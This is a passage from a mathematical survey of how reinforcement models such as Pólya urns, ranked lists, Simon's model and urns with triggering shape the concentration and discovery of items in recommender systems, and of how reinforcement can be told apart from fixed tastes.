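The recommender usually makes sales more concentrated. At p = 0.9 and r = 0.25, white's share always rises to about 93%. At p = 0.6 and r = 0.25, it converges to either 70% or 45%. The 45% outcome is more even than the original 60:40 split, but it happens only about 19% of the time. Averaging over both outcomes, Fleder and Hosanagar find higher concentration for nearly all values of p and r. They trace the exceptions mostly to the sales urn's starting balls. At p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, for example, a product that hardly anyone wants has a 42% chance of leading forever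 if the urn starts with one ball of each colour.

### A power law built into the list

Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, extend this kind of rule to any number of items. They assume that click probabilities depend only on the items' current ranking and that a higher rank gives an item an advantage. Under these assumptions, they prove that the ranking eventually stops changing. After that, clicks are independent draws with fixed probabilities, and the shares converge to those probabilities.

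Suppose that 500 items are equally appealing and that the chance of a click is proportional to 1/rank. The final shares then follow Zipf's law exactly, which a Pólya urn can't produce, and the top item gets about 15% of clicks. The density of shares has slope −2 instead of the urn's −1. But this power law follows directly from the assumption about how attention falls with rank, so a Zipf curve on a site with ranked lists may only reflect how far down people look.

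Which item gets which rank still depends on chance, and the lower ranks take a long time to settle. The click probabilities at ranks 100 and 101 differ by only 1%, so random variation can keep swapping the two items for about ten million clicks.

### Can the best item climb the list?

Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, add differences in quality to this kind of rule. A user inspects a few items, drawn with probability proportional to a negative power of their popularity rank, and clicks on the one of highest quality.

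With four items and probabilities proportional to 1/rank, each draw picks the items ranked first to fourth with probabilities 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. Suppose that the second-best item is currently the most popular, the best item is second in popularity, and users inspect two items, possibly the same one twice.

- The best item gets the click if it appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.76² = 0.42.
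- The second-best gets the click if it appears and the best one doesn't, which has probability 0.76² − 0.28² = 0.50.

The wrong order can therefore last forever. If users inspect three items instead, the probabilities become 0.56 and 0.42, and the best item eventually overtakes the others.

The number of items that users must inspect to guarantee the right order depends on how strongly the list favours popular items. If the list ignores popularity, two are enough for a catalogue of any size. If the rank exponent is between 0 and 1, the number grows without limit as the catalogue grows. For 100 films and an exponent around 0.5, it is nine. If the exponent is above 1, the number stays bounded, and it returns to two for very large exponents if all the inspected items are different.

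A mild preference for popular items does more harm than a strong one, because the best item gains ground mostly when users see it next to the item that has wrongly taken first place. A recommender with a strong preference shows these two together nearly every time. With a mild preference, it usually shows one of them next to a mediocre item, and the more popular of the two gets more of these easy wins.

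Users who always click on the most popular item make the problem worse. With 100 items and everyone else inspecting two, the second-best item can hold first place permanently once just 0.02% of users behave this way, even if the list ignores popularity. If the list is ranked by popularity, the right order is no longer guaranteed once these users make up half of the total, however many items the others inspect.

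Initial popularity doesn't matter in the long run if users inspect enough items, but otherwise it affects how often each wrong order occurs. In simulations by Gaeta and colleagues, wrong orders were about as common as the right one even when all items started equally popular.

According to *The few-get-richer* (2019), a class of items can attract a larger proportion of clicks when it contains fewer items. A likely reason is that interested users then concentrate their clicks on fewer items, which climb the list faster.

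### Copying the past, but only some of the time

Now suppose there is no list. With probability c, a user repeats one of their past clicks, chosen at random. Otherwise they follow a fixed taste, which picks a given item with probability p. If the item's share is x, then

$$\pi(x)=cx+(1-c)p.$$

For any c below 1, this equals x only at x = p, so the share converges to the user's taste. Users with the same taste end up with the same shares, whatever they clicked on first, rather than shares that follow a Beta distribution.

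A Pólya urn also mixes copying with fresh choices. After n clicks, the next click copies a random past click with probability n/(n + M r0) and otherwise goes to any item with equal probability. The chance of a fresh choice therefore falls towards zero as clicks accumulate, whereas here it stays at 1 − c. The urn produces permanent differences between users only because fresh choices die out.

The memory of early clicks fades slowly, though. Because π(x) − x = −(1 − c)(x − p), the gap between share and taste shrinks just as small deviations from equal shares do under the power rule, with c in place of β:

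$$x-p\propto t^{-(1-c)}.$$

At c = 0.9, halving the gap therefore takes about 1,000 times as many clicks.

Probabilists know the process as a step-reinforced random walk. *Strong limit theorems for step-reinforced random walks* (2023) reports a result by Bertoin on when the effect of chance early clicks outgrows ordinary noise. For c above 1/2, the gap between an item's click count and the count expected from taste grows like $n^c$ times a random factor that differs between users. For c below 1/2, the gap grows like √n, as it would for independent clicks. In *Functional limit theorems and phase transition for step reinforced random walks* (2025), Majumdar and Maulik show that the long-run average still converges when the chance of copying a past step depends on roughly a power of its position in the history.

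Suppose many users all have a 10% taste for the same artist and start with no clicks. If their clicks were independent, the standard deviation of the artist's share after 1,000 clicks would be about 1 percentage point. With c = 0.9, it is about 17 points after 1,000 clicks and still about 9 after a million. A Pólya urn with the same average share and a total initial weight of about 2 also ends with a standard deviation of 17 points. So over 1,000 clicks, users with a fixed taste can show as much spread as a Pólya urn, even though the two models make completely different long-run predictions.

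The model doesn't explain why a user's shares vary by several orders of magnitude across *items*. In the long run the shares equal the user's tastes, so any power law in the shares must already be in the tastes.

### Copying other people

Bressan, Leucci and colleagues (2016), in *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties*, let users copy each other as well. User u follows their own taste with probability $1-c_u$. Otherwise they pick a person v with probability $m_{uv}$ and repeat one of v's past purchases. For a given product, let $p_u$ be u's taste and $x_u$ the product's long-run share of u's purchases. This share must equal the probability that u's next purchase is the product, so

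$$x_u=(1-c_u)\,p_u+c_u\sum_v m_{uv}x_v.$$

There is one such equation for each user. If C is the diagonal matrix of copying probabilities and M here is the matrix of the $m_{uv}$, the solution for all users together is

$$x=(I-CM)^{-1}(I-C)\,p.$$

Bressan and colleagues prove that the expected shares converge to this solution from any starting history if the influence of each purchase eventually fades. If users copy uniformly from the whole history, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-(1-c)}$, where c is the largest copying probability. They prove this only for expected shares, but the actual shares also converged in their simulations with full histories.

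For example, suppose Ana's taste for a product is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2, and each copies the other half the time. The equations give long-run shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Ana and Ben become more alike, but the product's overall share stays at 50%. If Ben copies Ana but Ana copies nobody, the shares are 0.8 and 0.5, and the overall share rises to 65%. Copying therefore changes the overall share when some people have more influence than others.

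Here, users' fixed tastes keep their shares different and make the outcome predictable. In the linked urns of Crimaldi and colleagues, by contrast, any link eventually brings all users to the same random share.

Bressan and colleagues tested the formula on six social networks, including Facebook and Twitter, with up to 42 million users who copied 20% of the time. The product's market share changed by at most 0.2% of its value. They conclude that real social networks protect markets from distortion. But they drew the tastes at random, so the tastes of influential people mostly averaged out. A taste shared by many of them could have a much larger effect. When they added a single "media tycoon" who influenced everyone and always recommended the same product, that product's market share rose by between 5% and 50%, depending on the network and the distribution of tastes.

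### Memories with a limited reach

Bressan and colleagues also simulated users who copied only from the last 100 purchases. Current purchase probabilities then kept fluctuating, but the product's share of all purchases still converged to the value given by the formula, because users kept making some choices based on their own tastes. When users have no tastes of their own, the long-run outcome depends on how far back in the purchase history they copy from.

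*Subtractive random forests* (Broutin, Devroye and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommender with an infinite pool of topics, treated as if it had recommended a different one at each step before the start. At each new step, the system draws a random time lag and repeats the topic it recommended that many steps earlier. Linking each step to the earlier step it copies produces the forest in the title, with one tree for each topic.

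If the average lag is finite and one-step lags are possible, the system eventually recommends the same topic forever. Suppose the lag is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, so that its mean is 2. All the steps in a stretch have the same topic if no later lag reaches back past the first step. When the stretch is i steps long, the next lag reaches back past its start with probability $2^{-i}$. The stretch therefore lasts forever with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, which is about 0.29. If it ends, a new stretch begins with the same chance of lasting, so one eventually lasts forever. The most recent topic in the initial pool becomes the permanent one with probability 1/2, the topic before it with probability 1/4, and so on.

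If the average lag is infinite and every lag is possible, the system recommends each topic only finitely many times. The lag at step n reaches back into the initial pool if it is at least n, and the chances of this, added up over all steps, equal the average lag. When the average lag is infinite, the system returns to the pool infinitely often and keeps bringing in other topics.

In *Subtractive Random Forests with Two Choices* (Calvillo, Devroye and Lugosi, 2026), the system draws two independent lags and offers the two corresponding topics, and the user picks the one they like better. Suppose the chance of a lag of at least $n$ falls like $n^{-q}$, and the user's liking for each topic in the pool is random.

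- If q is above 1, the average lag is finite and the user only ever sees a limited set of topics. In a simulation with q = 1.2, the user got stuck on one that wasn't the best.
- If q is above 1/2 and at most 1, the system keeps returning to the pool, but only finitely often with both lags at once. The user can therefore turn down an untested topic in favour of an earlier good one, and the recommendations get ever closer to the best the pool can offer.
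- If q is at most 1/2, both lags reach into the pool infinitely often, and the user then has to accept an untested topic. For nearly all such lag distributions, recommendations still become near-optimal most of the time, but occasional bad ones never stop.

A little choice therefore makes long memories useful, but it can't make up for a memory that is too short for the system to explore. Calvillo and colleagues describe the model as deliberately abstract, and it doesn't include personal features or content.

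### More variety for each user, less for everyone

Simulations with working recommendation algorithms usually measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is calculated from the Lorenz curve. This curve plots the cumulative fraction of sales against the fraction of products, with the products sorted from least to most sold. If all products sell equally, the curve is a diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the total area under the diagonal. It is 0 when sales are equal and close to 1 when a few products out of many account for nearly all sales. In the four-item example from the first section, Ana's ratings of 17, 1, 1 and 1 have a Gini coefficient of 0.6, and the items' popularities of 19, 19, 19 and 3 have a Gini coefficient of 0.2.

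Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 customers and 50 products as points on a map. Customers preferred nearby products but knew only some of them. A recommendation made a customer aware of a product and temporarily made that product more attractive. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

| | Gini coefficient of sales | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| Before recommendations | 0.72 | 1.67 |
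| Standard collaborative filtering | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Collaborative filtering that discounts popular products | 0.74 | 1.83 |

With the discount, individual customers bought a wider range of products, but total sales became slightly more concentrated. This can happen when the products people discover are new to them but already popular with others. Suppose three customers each buy a different product, and a recommender then leads the second and third to split their purchases evenly between their usual product and the first customer's. The average number of products per person rises from 1 to 1.67, but the first customer's product goes from a third of all sales to two thirds.

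How much a recommender changes sales concentration, and in which direction, depends on what it replaces and how it influences customers. A list of the five best-selling products produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, so replacing such a list with collaborative filtering would make sales less concentrated. When recommendations only informed customers about products, without making the products more attractive, the discounting version slightly reduced concentration.

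### Amazon and Last.fm

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* examines the same pattern in simulations that start from real histories. After filtering, the Amazon data cover 1,021 customers and 1,448 items, such as coffee, and the data from the music site Last.fm cover 366 users and 9,254 artists. The simulations ran eight algorithms for 24 months and retrained them monthly. A user picks from the system's list of 20 items with a probability called the adoption rate, which ranged from 0 to 1, and otherwise chooses independently.

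On Amazon, higher adoption generally made total purchases more concentrated. The increase was largest with SpectralCF, which looks for patterns in the whole network of users and items. The Gini coefficient of purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, as the most popular items gained many purchases and the rest of the catalogue gained almost none. ItemKNN, which uses item–item collaborative filtering, also favoured the most popular items but increased purchases of mid-ranked and niche items too.

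The range of items each algorithm recommended probably explains much of this. In tests before the simulation, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7% of the Amazon catalogue, or about 25 items, compared with 61% for ItemKNN. The three algorithms with the steepest increases in concentration also had the lowest coverage. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* contains an extreme case in which the LightGCN algorithm recommended only the 20 most popular items, and purchases of all the others stayed at their initial levels. This produced a sharp drop in purchases after rank 20, which no Pólya urn would produce.

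On Last.fm, the distribution of plays over artists changed much less. ItemKNN brought new listeners to niche artists but almost none to the top artists, whose extra plays came mainly from existing listeners.

Both simulation studies find that each user's purchases or plays generally become more evenly spread as adoption rises, sharply on Last.fm. But *The Diversity Paradox revisited* finds that individual diversity falls over the 24 months at any fixed adoption rate. It concludes that the apparent benefit to individuals is illusory because the feedback loop gradually narrows their choices.

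The measure makes this conclusion doubtful. The individual Gini coefficient includes only items that the user has already chosen, so it is 0 after the first click and tends to rise as the counts add up. A user who always gives three artists 80%, 10% and 10% of their plays would go from 0 to about 0.47 without changing their behaviour. If the counts accumulate over the simulation, as the definition suggests, some of the reported narrowing would appear even if tastes were fixed. The rise also occurs at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where users ignore the recommendations.

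Even at zero adoption, the simulated users don't have fixed tastes. When they choose independently, 40% of the items they consider are generally popular and another 40% are their own past favourites. The simulation therefore compares one kind of reinforcement with another, and can't show how recommendations would affect people with fixed tastes.

### Long-run outcomes under each rule

| Rule | Long-run outcome | Do initial conditions matter? |
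|---|---|---|
| Pólya urn | Random shares, spread over a continuous range | Yes |
| Recommender always shows the leader; taste p, acceptance r | Share of p(1 − r) or p(1 − r) + r | Only if both are possible |
| Clicks depend only on rank; equal items | Fixed shares for each rank, with items in random order | Yes |
| Ranked list; users click on the best item they inspect | Order by quality if users inspect enough items, otherwise one of several orders | Only if users inspect too few |
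| Copy own past with probability c, otherwise follow taste | Shares equal taste | No, but their effect fades only as $t^{-(1-c)}$ |
| Copy other people's past, otherwise follow taste | Fixed mixture of everyone's tastes | No |
| One random lag, finite average | One topic forever | Yes |
| One random lag, infinite average | Every topic eventually disappears | No |
| Two random lags, finite average | Limited set of topics, not necessarily including the best | Yes |
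| Two random lags, q above 1/2 and at most 1 | Recommendations approach the best in the pool | No |
| Two random lags, q at most 1/2 | Usually near the best, with endless lapses | No |

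## New items: how a growing catalogue gives a different power law

Most of the models so far have a fixed catalogue in which every item starts at the same time. Real catalogues grow, so a song released last week competes with songs that have had years to collect plays. If new items arrive steadily and reinforcement is proportional, the counts again follow a power law. This power law is steeper than the one for a user's shares in a Pólya urn and has a different cause.

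### Simon's model step by step

In *On a class of skew distribution functions*, Simon (1955) noticed that word frequencies in prose and the numbers of papers by different scientists have similar skewed distributions. He conjectured that if such different phenomena share anything, it is the structure of the underlying probability mechanism.

In Simon's model, each choice goes to a new item with fixed probability ν. Otherwise it repeats an old item, with probability proportional to the number of times people have chosen that item. A new item enters with a count of 1. After t choices there are about νt items, and their counts sum to t.

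Let $n_k$ be the expected number of items with count k. This group gains an item when someone chooses an item with count k − 1, and loses one when someone chooses an item with count k. For k of 2 or more, one choice therefore changes $n_k$ on average by

$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\big[(k-1)\,n_{k-1}-k\,n_k\big]}{t}.$$

For k = 1 the gain is ν instead, from new items. Now suppose that the fraction of items with count k settles at $f_k$, so that $n_k=\nu t f_k$. Each choice then raises $n_k$ by $\nu f_k$. Setting this equal to the expression above and cancelling ν gives

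$$f_1=\frac{1}{2-\nu},\qquad \frac{f_k}{f_{k-1}}=\frac{k-1}{k+\frac{1}{1-\nu}}.$$

For large k, the ratio is about 1 − γ/k with γ = 1 + 1/(1 − ν). Successive values of $k^{-\gamma}$ have the same ratio, so

$$f_k\propto k^{-\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\nu}\right)}.$$

Chung and colleagues use the same recurrence and note that, for proportional reinforcement, one can easily prove that the fractions settle. The exact solution is the Yule–Simon distribution, which Udny Yule found in 1925 for the number of species in a genus.

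| | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent γ | 2.11 | 3 |
| Average count | 10 | 2 |
| Items chosen only once | 53% | 67% |
| Items chosen at least 100 times | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Items chosen at least 1,000 times | 0.05% | 0.0002% |

The exponent can't be below 2, and it approaches 2 as ν goes to zero. An item's count falls with its rank $R$ as $R^{-(1-\nu)}$, so a small ν gives nearly the classic form of Zipf's law.

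At ν = 0.5 the distribution is exactly 4/(k(k + 1)(k + 2)). Choi, Sethuraman and Venkataramani (2014), in *A scaling limit for the degree distribution in sublinear preferential attachment schemes*, give the same formula for the Barabási–Albert model of a growing network. In that model, each new node links to one old node with probability proportional to the number of links the old node already has, a rule called preferential attachment. Every link joins a new node to an old one, so half of all link ends are "new", as in Simon's model with ν = 0.5.

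### Older items are bigger

The power law comes mostly from differences in the items' ages. An item with count k gains (1 − ν)k/t per choice on average, so an item that arrived at time s has an average count of about $(t/s)^{1-\nu}$. At ν = 0.1, an item that arrived 1% of the way through the history has about 63 choices on average, while one that arrived halfway through has about two. Arrival times are spread evenly, so the fraction of items with an average count above k is about $k^{-1/(1-\nu)}$, which gives the exponent γ again.

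In Simon's model, the counts of items of the same age do not follow a power law. Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2016), in *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*, find in simulations that the counts of items with the same place in the order of arrival are roughly exponentially distributed, like the shares in a large Pólya urn with r0 = 1. One could therefore test Simon's explanation on a real site by plotting only items released in the same month.

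Dodds and colleagues calculate that the first item stays about 1/ν times as large as the power law implies, however long the process runs, because it receives all of the roughly 1/ν choices made before the second item arrives. Their example is 692 papers with "scale-free networks" in the title. The rank exponent of the papers' citations implies ν ≈ 0.11. The paper that founded the field has 9.78 times as many citations as the fitted line implies, which gives ν ≈ 0.10. The two estimates are close, but at most about 6% of the founding paper's citations come from those 692 papers, so most of its lead comes from outside the process being modelled.

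Arriving early doesn't guarantee success for the other items. From about the tenth item on, 95% of an item's final ranks fall within a range spanning two orders of magnitude. Every item is eventually chosen a second time, but the average wait is infinite. At ν = 0.1, an item that arrives after a million choices has a 50% chance of waiting at least 1.2 million more.

An item's count grows as $t^{1-\nu}$, so its share of all choices shrinks as $t^{-\nu}$, whereas in a Pólya urn shares settle at random positive values. The decline is slow: at ν = 0.1, the total number of choices must grow about 1,000-fold for an item's share to halve.

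The initial weight now affects the exponent. Suppose the chance of repeating an item is proportional to its count plus a constant c, for example because the site gives every new song some exposure. The total weight is then t(1 + cν), and the same derivation gives

$$\gamma=1+\frac{1+c\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

At ν = 0.1, the exponent rises from 2.11 to 2.22 for c = 1 and to 3.22 for c = 10, and the distribution is still a power law in each case. *Random tree growth with general weight function* (Rudas, 2004) proves more generally that a growing tree has a power-law degree distribution whenever the attachment weight is asymptotically linear.

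### Site visits in the 1990s

*Novelty and Social Search in the World Wide Web* (Huberman and Adamic, 1998) applies this model to website visits. Sites are the colours and visitors are the balls. A user finds a site independently with probability ν and otherwise follows a recommendation, which leads to a site with probability proportional to its number of past visitors. Recommendations here include links, brand recognition and advice from friends.

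They counted the different visitors to each site in two sets of records.

| | AOL, 3 December 1997 | Boston University, January–February 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 47,399 | 558 |
| Sites | 93,838 | 2,225 |
| Fitted exponent | 2.03 ± 0.05 | 2.08 ± 0.08 |
| Novelty rate ν they infer | below 0.1 | below 0.2 |

AOL records for 5 December, covering 23,316 users and 87,430 sites, gave an exponent similar to the one from two days earlier. Huberman and Adamic conclude that at least nine in ten AOL users visiting new sites were following recommendations.

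The data fit a power law well, but an exponent near 2 implies a small ν only if Simon's mechanism produced it, and the records don't show why anyone visited a site. The estimates of ν also differ somewhat. The exponent of 2.03 gives ν ≈ 0.03, while the exponent of 0.9 from a plot of sites by rank gives ν ≈ 0.1.

A more direct estimate of ν is the number of sites divided by the number of visits, counting each user once per site. For ν to be below 0.1 on 5 December, the average AOL user would have had to visit more than 37 different sites that day. That seems like a lot for 1997, but this is only a rough test, because a one-day record misses most of a site's past visits. Huberman and Adamic point out that a short record also lowers the fitted exponent, because it makes sites that people visit daily look larger than sites they visit monthly.

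### When reinforcement is not proportional

Chung and colleagues prove that if the chance of repeating an item is proportional to its count raised to a power β above 1, one item dominates, and the probability that the next choice goes either to that item or to a new one tends to 1. Only finitely many items ever reach a count of k if k < (k − 1)β. All but finitely many items therefore stay below a count of 4 when β = 1.5, and below 12 when β = 1.1.

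For β below 1, their result was conditional. They assumed that the fractions $f_k$ settle, and that the average of $k^{\beta}$ over all items settles at the matching value. For β between 0 and 1 they then derived

$$f_k\propto k^{-\beta}\,e^{-Kk^{1-\beta}/(1-\beta)},$$

where K depends on β and ν. This is a stretched exponential, which eventually falls faster than any power law. (As an exact proportionality it requires β above 1/2, but the leading behaviour is right for smaller β too.) Choi and colleagues proved in 2014 that the fractions do settle, so the result no longer depends on the assumptions.

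The difference may not show in a short record. By a rough calculation for ν = 0.1, about 0.6% of items have at least 100 choices whether β is 0.5 or 1. But at β = 0.5, fewer than one in ten million have at least 1,000 choices, compared with one in 2,000 at β = 1.

Unlike in a fixed catalogue, the counts stay unequal when β is below 1, because new items keep arriving.

Collevecchio, Cotar and LiCalzi (2013), in *On a preferential attachment and generalized Pólya's urn model*, extend the comparison to a general reinforcement function f(k), with a novelty rate that may vary but stays below a fixed number less than 1. Every item's count grows forever exactly when the sum of 1/f(k) is infinite, as in a fixed catalogue. If the sum is finite, only one item's count grows forever, under a mild extra condition. If items have different reinforcement functions and later arrivals attract choices strongly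 enough, each leader eventually loses its place to a newcomer, and every item ends with a finite count.

### One discovery opens up others

Simon's constant novelty rate poorly describes someone who explores quickly at first and then slows down. In the Hoppe urn the rate falls, but so fast that the number of different items grows only logarithmically. In the urn with triggering, which Tria and colleagues analyse, the rate falls more slowly than in the Hoppe urn. This model is based on Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of things one step away from what already exists. Hearing a first jazz record, for example, might lead a listener to several others.

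After each draw, the ball goes back into the urn with ρ more balls of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, the urn also gains ν′ + 1 balls, each of a different new colour. ν′ is a number of balls, unlike Simon's ν, which is a probability.

Suppose n draws have produced D different colours. Each first draw removes one ball from the untried colours and adds ν′ + 1, a net gain of ν′. If the urn started with $N_0$ balls, all of different colours, the chance that the next draw is something new is

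$$\frac{N_0+\nu' D}{N_0+(\nu'+1)D+\rho n}\;\approx\;\frac{\nu'}{\rho}\cdot\frac{D}{n}$$

when n is large and D is much smaller than n. Solving dD/dn = (ν′/ρ)(D/n) gives

$$D\propto n^{\nu'/\rho}.$$

This is Heaps' law, which holds when ν′ is below ρ. With ν′ = 5 and ρ = 10, a listener needs 100 times as many plays to discover 10 times as many artists. If ν′ equals ρ, D grows as n/log n. If ν′ is above ρ, D grows in proportion to n, as in Simon's model.

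The exponent for ranked frequencies follows from the items' ages. When ν′ is below ρ, the fraction of draws that introduce new items shrinks toward zero, so after n draws an item first drawn at time s has a count of roughly n/s. About $s^{\nu'/\rho}$ items are older, and older items tend to have higher counts, so the item's rank R is also roughly $s^{\nu'/\rho}$. Its count is therefore proportional to $R^{-\rho/\nu'}$. With ν′ = 5 and ρ = 10, the item at rank 100 has about a hundredth as many draws as the item at rank 10.

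The exponent for growth in the number of different items is the reciprocal of the exponent for the fall in frequency with rank. In the Gutenberg collection of books, Tria and colleagues find that the number of different words grows with an exponent of about 0.44, while the frequencies of rare words fall with rank at an exponent of about 2.25, and 1/2.25 is 0.44. But they show that independent draws from a fixed power law produce the same relation, so the relation isn't evidence of triggering or reinforcement.

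The variation in D between histories is more informative. With independent draws from one fixed distribution, the standard deviation of D grows as the square root of its mean. In the urn with triggering, when ν′ is below ρ, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, as it does in real texts. Tria and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern in texts could also arise because books on different topics use different vocabularies.

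The table compares the growing catalogues with the fixed one, where a user's shares follow a Beta distribution.

| | Pólya urn, fixed catalogue | Simon's model | Urn with triggering, ν′ below ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | A user's shares | Items' counts | Items' counts |
| Exponent of the density | Near −1 for small shares | −(1 + 1/(1 − ν)), so steeper than −2 | −(1 + ν′/ρ), between −1 and −2 |
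| Plot by rank | Curves downwards | Slope −(1 − ν) | Slope −ρ/ν′ |
| What sets the exponent | Small initial weight of each item | Chance that a choice is new | New colours opened up, relative to copies added |
| Role of initial weight | Sets the exponent and the shape at high shares | Extra weight makes the power law steeper | Number of starting balls doesn't affect the exponent |
| Different items after n choices | Grows roughly as log n in a very large catalogue with fixed total initial weight | νn | Proportional to $n^{\nu'/\rho}$ |
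| Age of items | All the same | Older items larger on average | Older items larger on average |

### What a recommender does to discovery

De Marzo, Gravino and Loreto (2023), in *Recommender systems may enhance the discovery of novelties*, give each simulated user an urn with triggering and link the urns by user–user collaborative filtering. The rule is the one Bellina and colleagues use with α = β = 1, except that each user's catalogue grows. New items become available to all users in the same order, so a user who has explored less has access to a subset of the items available to one who has explored more. The recommender lets the user with the smaller set pick items from the larger one.

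For many users, they estimate that the number of different items a user has tried grows with exponent

$$\frac{\nu'}{\rho}+\frac12,$$

up to a maximum of 1. A user with ν′ = 3 and ρ = 100 would have an exponent of 0.03 alone and 0.53 with the recommender. In simulations with 128 users, the recommender did speed up discovery. But when ρ was very large, the exponent settled below the predicted 1/2, though still above zero.

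The extra 1/2 comes from users catching up with others who have tried more items. The calculation assumes that half of the other users are ahead, by about D items on average. De Marzo and colleagues take this gap from urns without a recommender, although their recommender makes users more alike. In their equation, the user who has tried the most items has nobody to catch up with, so this user's total grows no faster than $n^{\nu'/\rho}$. The average can't outgrow that total forever, so the equation's long-run exponent can't include the extra 1/2. The simulations probably show more discovery because two users who have tried equally many items may have tried different ones, which the equation ignores. The simulations support the claim that the recommender helps, but not the formula for how much.

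"Discovery" here means trying an item that is new to that user. As users discover more, the similarities between them all tend to 1, so they end up playing the same items in the same proportions. This is also a reason to doubt the claim by Bellina, De Marzo and colleagues that α = β = 1 lies in an "optimal region" for personalization.

De Marzo and colleagues also tried matrix factorization, which predicts ratings by approximating the table of users and items with two smaller tables. With this method, users split into groups with different favourites. Discovery followed a similar power law, but each user had tried fewer items at any given time.

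Another simulation used fixed similarities between 128 real Last.fm users, calculated from their plays of artists with at least 1,000 plays. Discovery was again faster with a recommender than without one. But the model generated all the clicks, so the result doesn't show that real listeners discover more music when they follow recommendations.

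## Reinforcement or settled taste: how to tell them apart

A listener may play one band far more than any other because early plays led to later ones, or because they like the band and would have played it as often whatever they heard first. If reinforcement follows the Pólya urn rule exactly, no amount of listening data can separate these explanations, but an experiment that changes the early plays can.

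### Two populations with the same records

Two large hypothetical populations of users choose between items A and B. Users in the urn population are all alike and follow the urn rule with r0 = 1. In the fixed-taste population, each user chooses A with a constant probability p, independently on every click, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users. The probability of a click history in the fixed-taste population is therefore its probability given p, averaged over all values of p.

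| Clicks | Urn | Fixed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | $\int_0^1 p^3\,dp = 1/4$ |
| A, A, B | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | $\int_0^1 p^2(1-p)\,dp = 1/3-1/4 = 1/12$ |
| A, B, A | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | $\int_0^1 p(1-p)p\,dp = 1/12$ |
| B, A, A | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | $\int_0^1 (1-p)p^2\,dp = 1/12$ |

Swapping A and B gives the other four histories. Past clicks also predict the next click in the same way in both populations. After two clicks on A, an urn user clicks on A again with probability 3/4. In the fixed-taste population, the probability of three A clicks divided by the probability of two is (1/4)/(1/3), which is also 3/4. No user's taste has changed there, but those who click on A twice are mostly people who liked A all along.

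De Finetti's theorem lets the urn be described either with reinforcement or with fixed Dirichlet tastes. For any number of items and any initial weight, every possible history has the same probability under both descriptions, so anything a researcher calculates from the histories also has the same distribution under both. The theorem covers every infinite exchangeable sequence, and *Exchangeable Hoeffding decompositions over finite sets* (2012) adds that only one distribution of fixed tastes can reproduce a given sequence.

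A Beta-shaped spread of shares is therefore not evidence that past choices caused later ones. Neither is a high rate of repeats or a lasting favourite, and adding more users or longer histories doesn't change this.

This result can fail when the sequence of choices is not endless. For example, if an urn holds one ball of each colour, A and B, and we draw both without replacement, the orders A, B and B, A are equally likely. A mixture of independent choices cannot reproduce this, because it would sometimes produce A, A or B, B.

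*Extreme shock models* (2010) describes another interpretation of the urn, as a model of learning. Suppose a site models a listener's tastes as fixed, with a Dirichlet prior. After n plays, $k_i$ of them of artist i, the estimated probability that artist i comes next is $(r_0+k_i)/(Mr_0+n)$. This is the same as the urn rule, but the ratings now change because the site has more data about the listener, whose tastes stay the same.

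A spread of shares that isn't a Beta distribution would count against the Pólya urn, but not against reinforcement in general. Suppose half the users choose A 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. For a user picked at random, the chance of a click on A is 50% at first, 82% after one click on A and 89% after two. Identical users whose habits strengthened on this schedule would produce the same histories. For any population with fixed tastes, there is a reinforcement rule that does this, although it may look contrived.

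### Accidents, unemployment and coffee

Statisticians met this problem before Eggenberger and Pólya published their urn. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, studied repeated attacks of disease and accidents, including those among women in munitions factories. Some workers had many more accidents than the Poisson law predicts. One accident may have made the next more likely, for example by shaking a worker's nerves, or some workers may have been more accident-prone from the start.

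Suppose each worker has a fixed accident rate, and the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape a and mean a/τ. For a worker who has had k accidents in time t, the expected rate from then on is

$$\frac{a+k}{\tau+t}.$$

With a = 1 and τ = 2 years, the average worker has one accident every two years. After a year, we should expect one accident every three years from a worker who has had none, and one a year from a worker who has had two. But the accident records would have exactly the same probabilities if all workers started out identical and each one's *actual* risk followed this formula.

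In both cases the number of accidents follows a negative binomial distribution, which Eggenberger and Pólya also obtained from their urn. William Feller pointed out in 1943 that this distribution fits two opposite explanations, true contagion and the apparent contagion that comes from differences between people. If accidents cause more accidents, preventing the first one also prevents some later ones. Otherwise, a factory would do better to move accident-prone workers to safer jobs.

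The economist James Heckman studied the same problem in employment. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Unemployment may itself damage their prospects, an effect Heckman called state dependence, or they may differ from other people in ways the records don't show.

Fixed tastes became the standard assumption in marketing models. In *The Dirichlet* (1984), Goodhardt, Ehrenberg and Chatfield assumed that each household has fixed probabilities of buying each brand. These probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution across households, with larger parameters for larger brands. Suppose the parameters for coffee sum to 1, so that a brand with 40% of purchases has a parameter of 0.4 and a brand with 5% has 0.05. A household that has just bought the larger brand buys it again with probability 1.4/2, or 70%. For the smaller brand, the probability is 1.05/2,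 or about 53%.

These repeat rates look like loyalty created by purchases, and an urn with the same starting weights would also produce them. But the two models' predictions differ for free samples. If the smaller brand gives a packet to randomly chosen households, and the packet has the same effect as a purchase, 53% of those households choose the brand next time under the urn model, compared with 5% if tastes are fixed.

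### What breaks the tie

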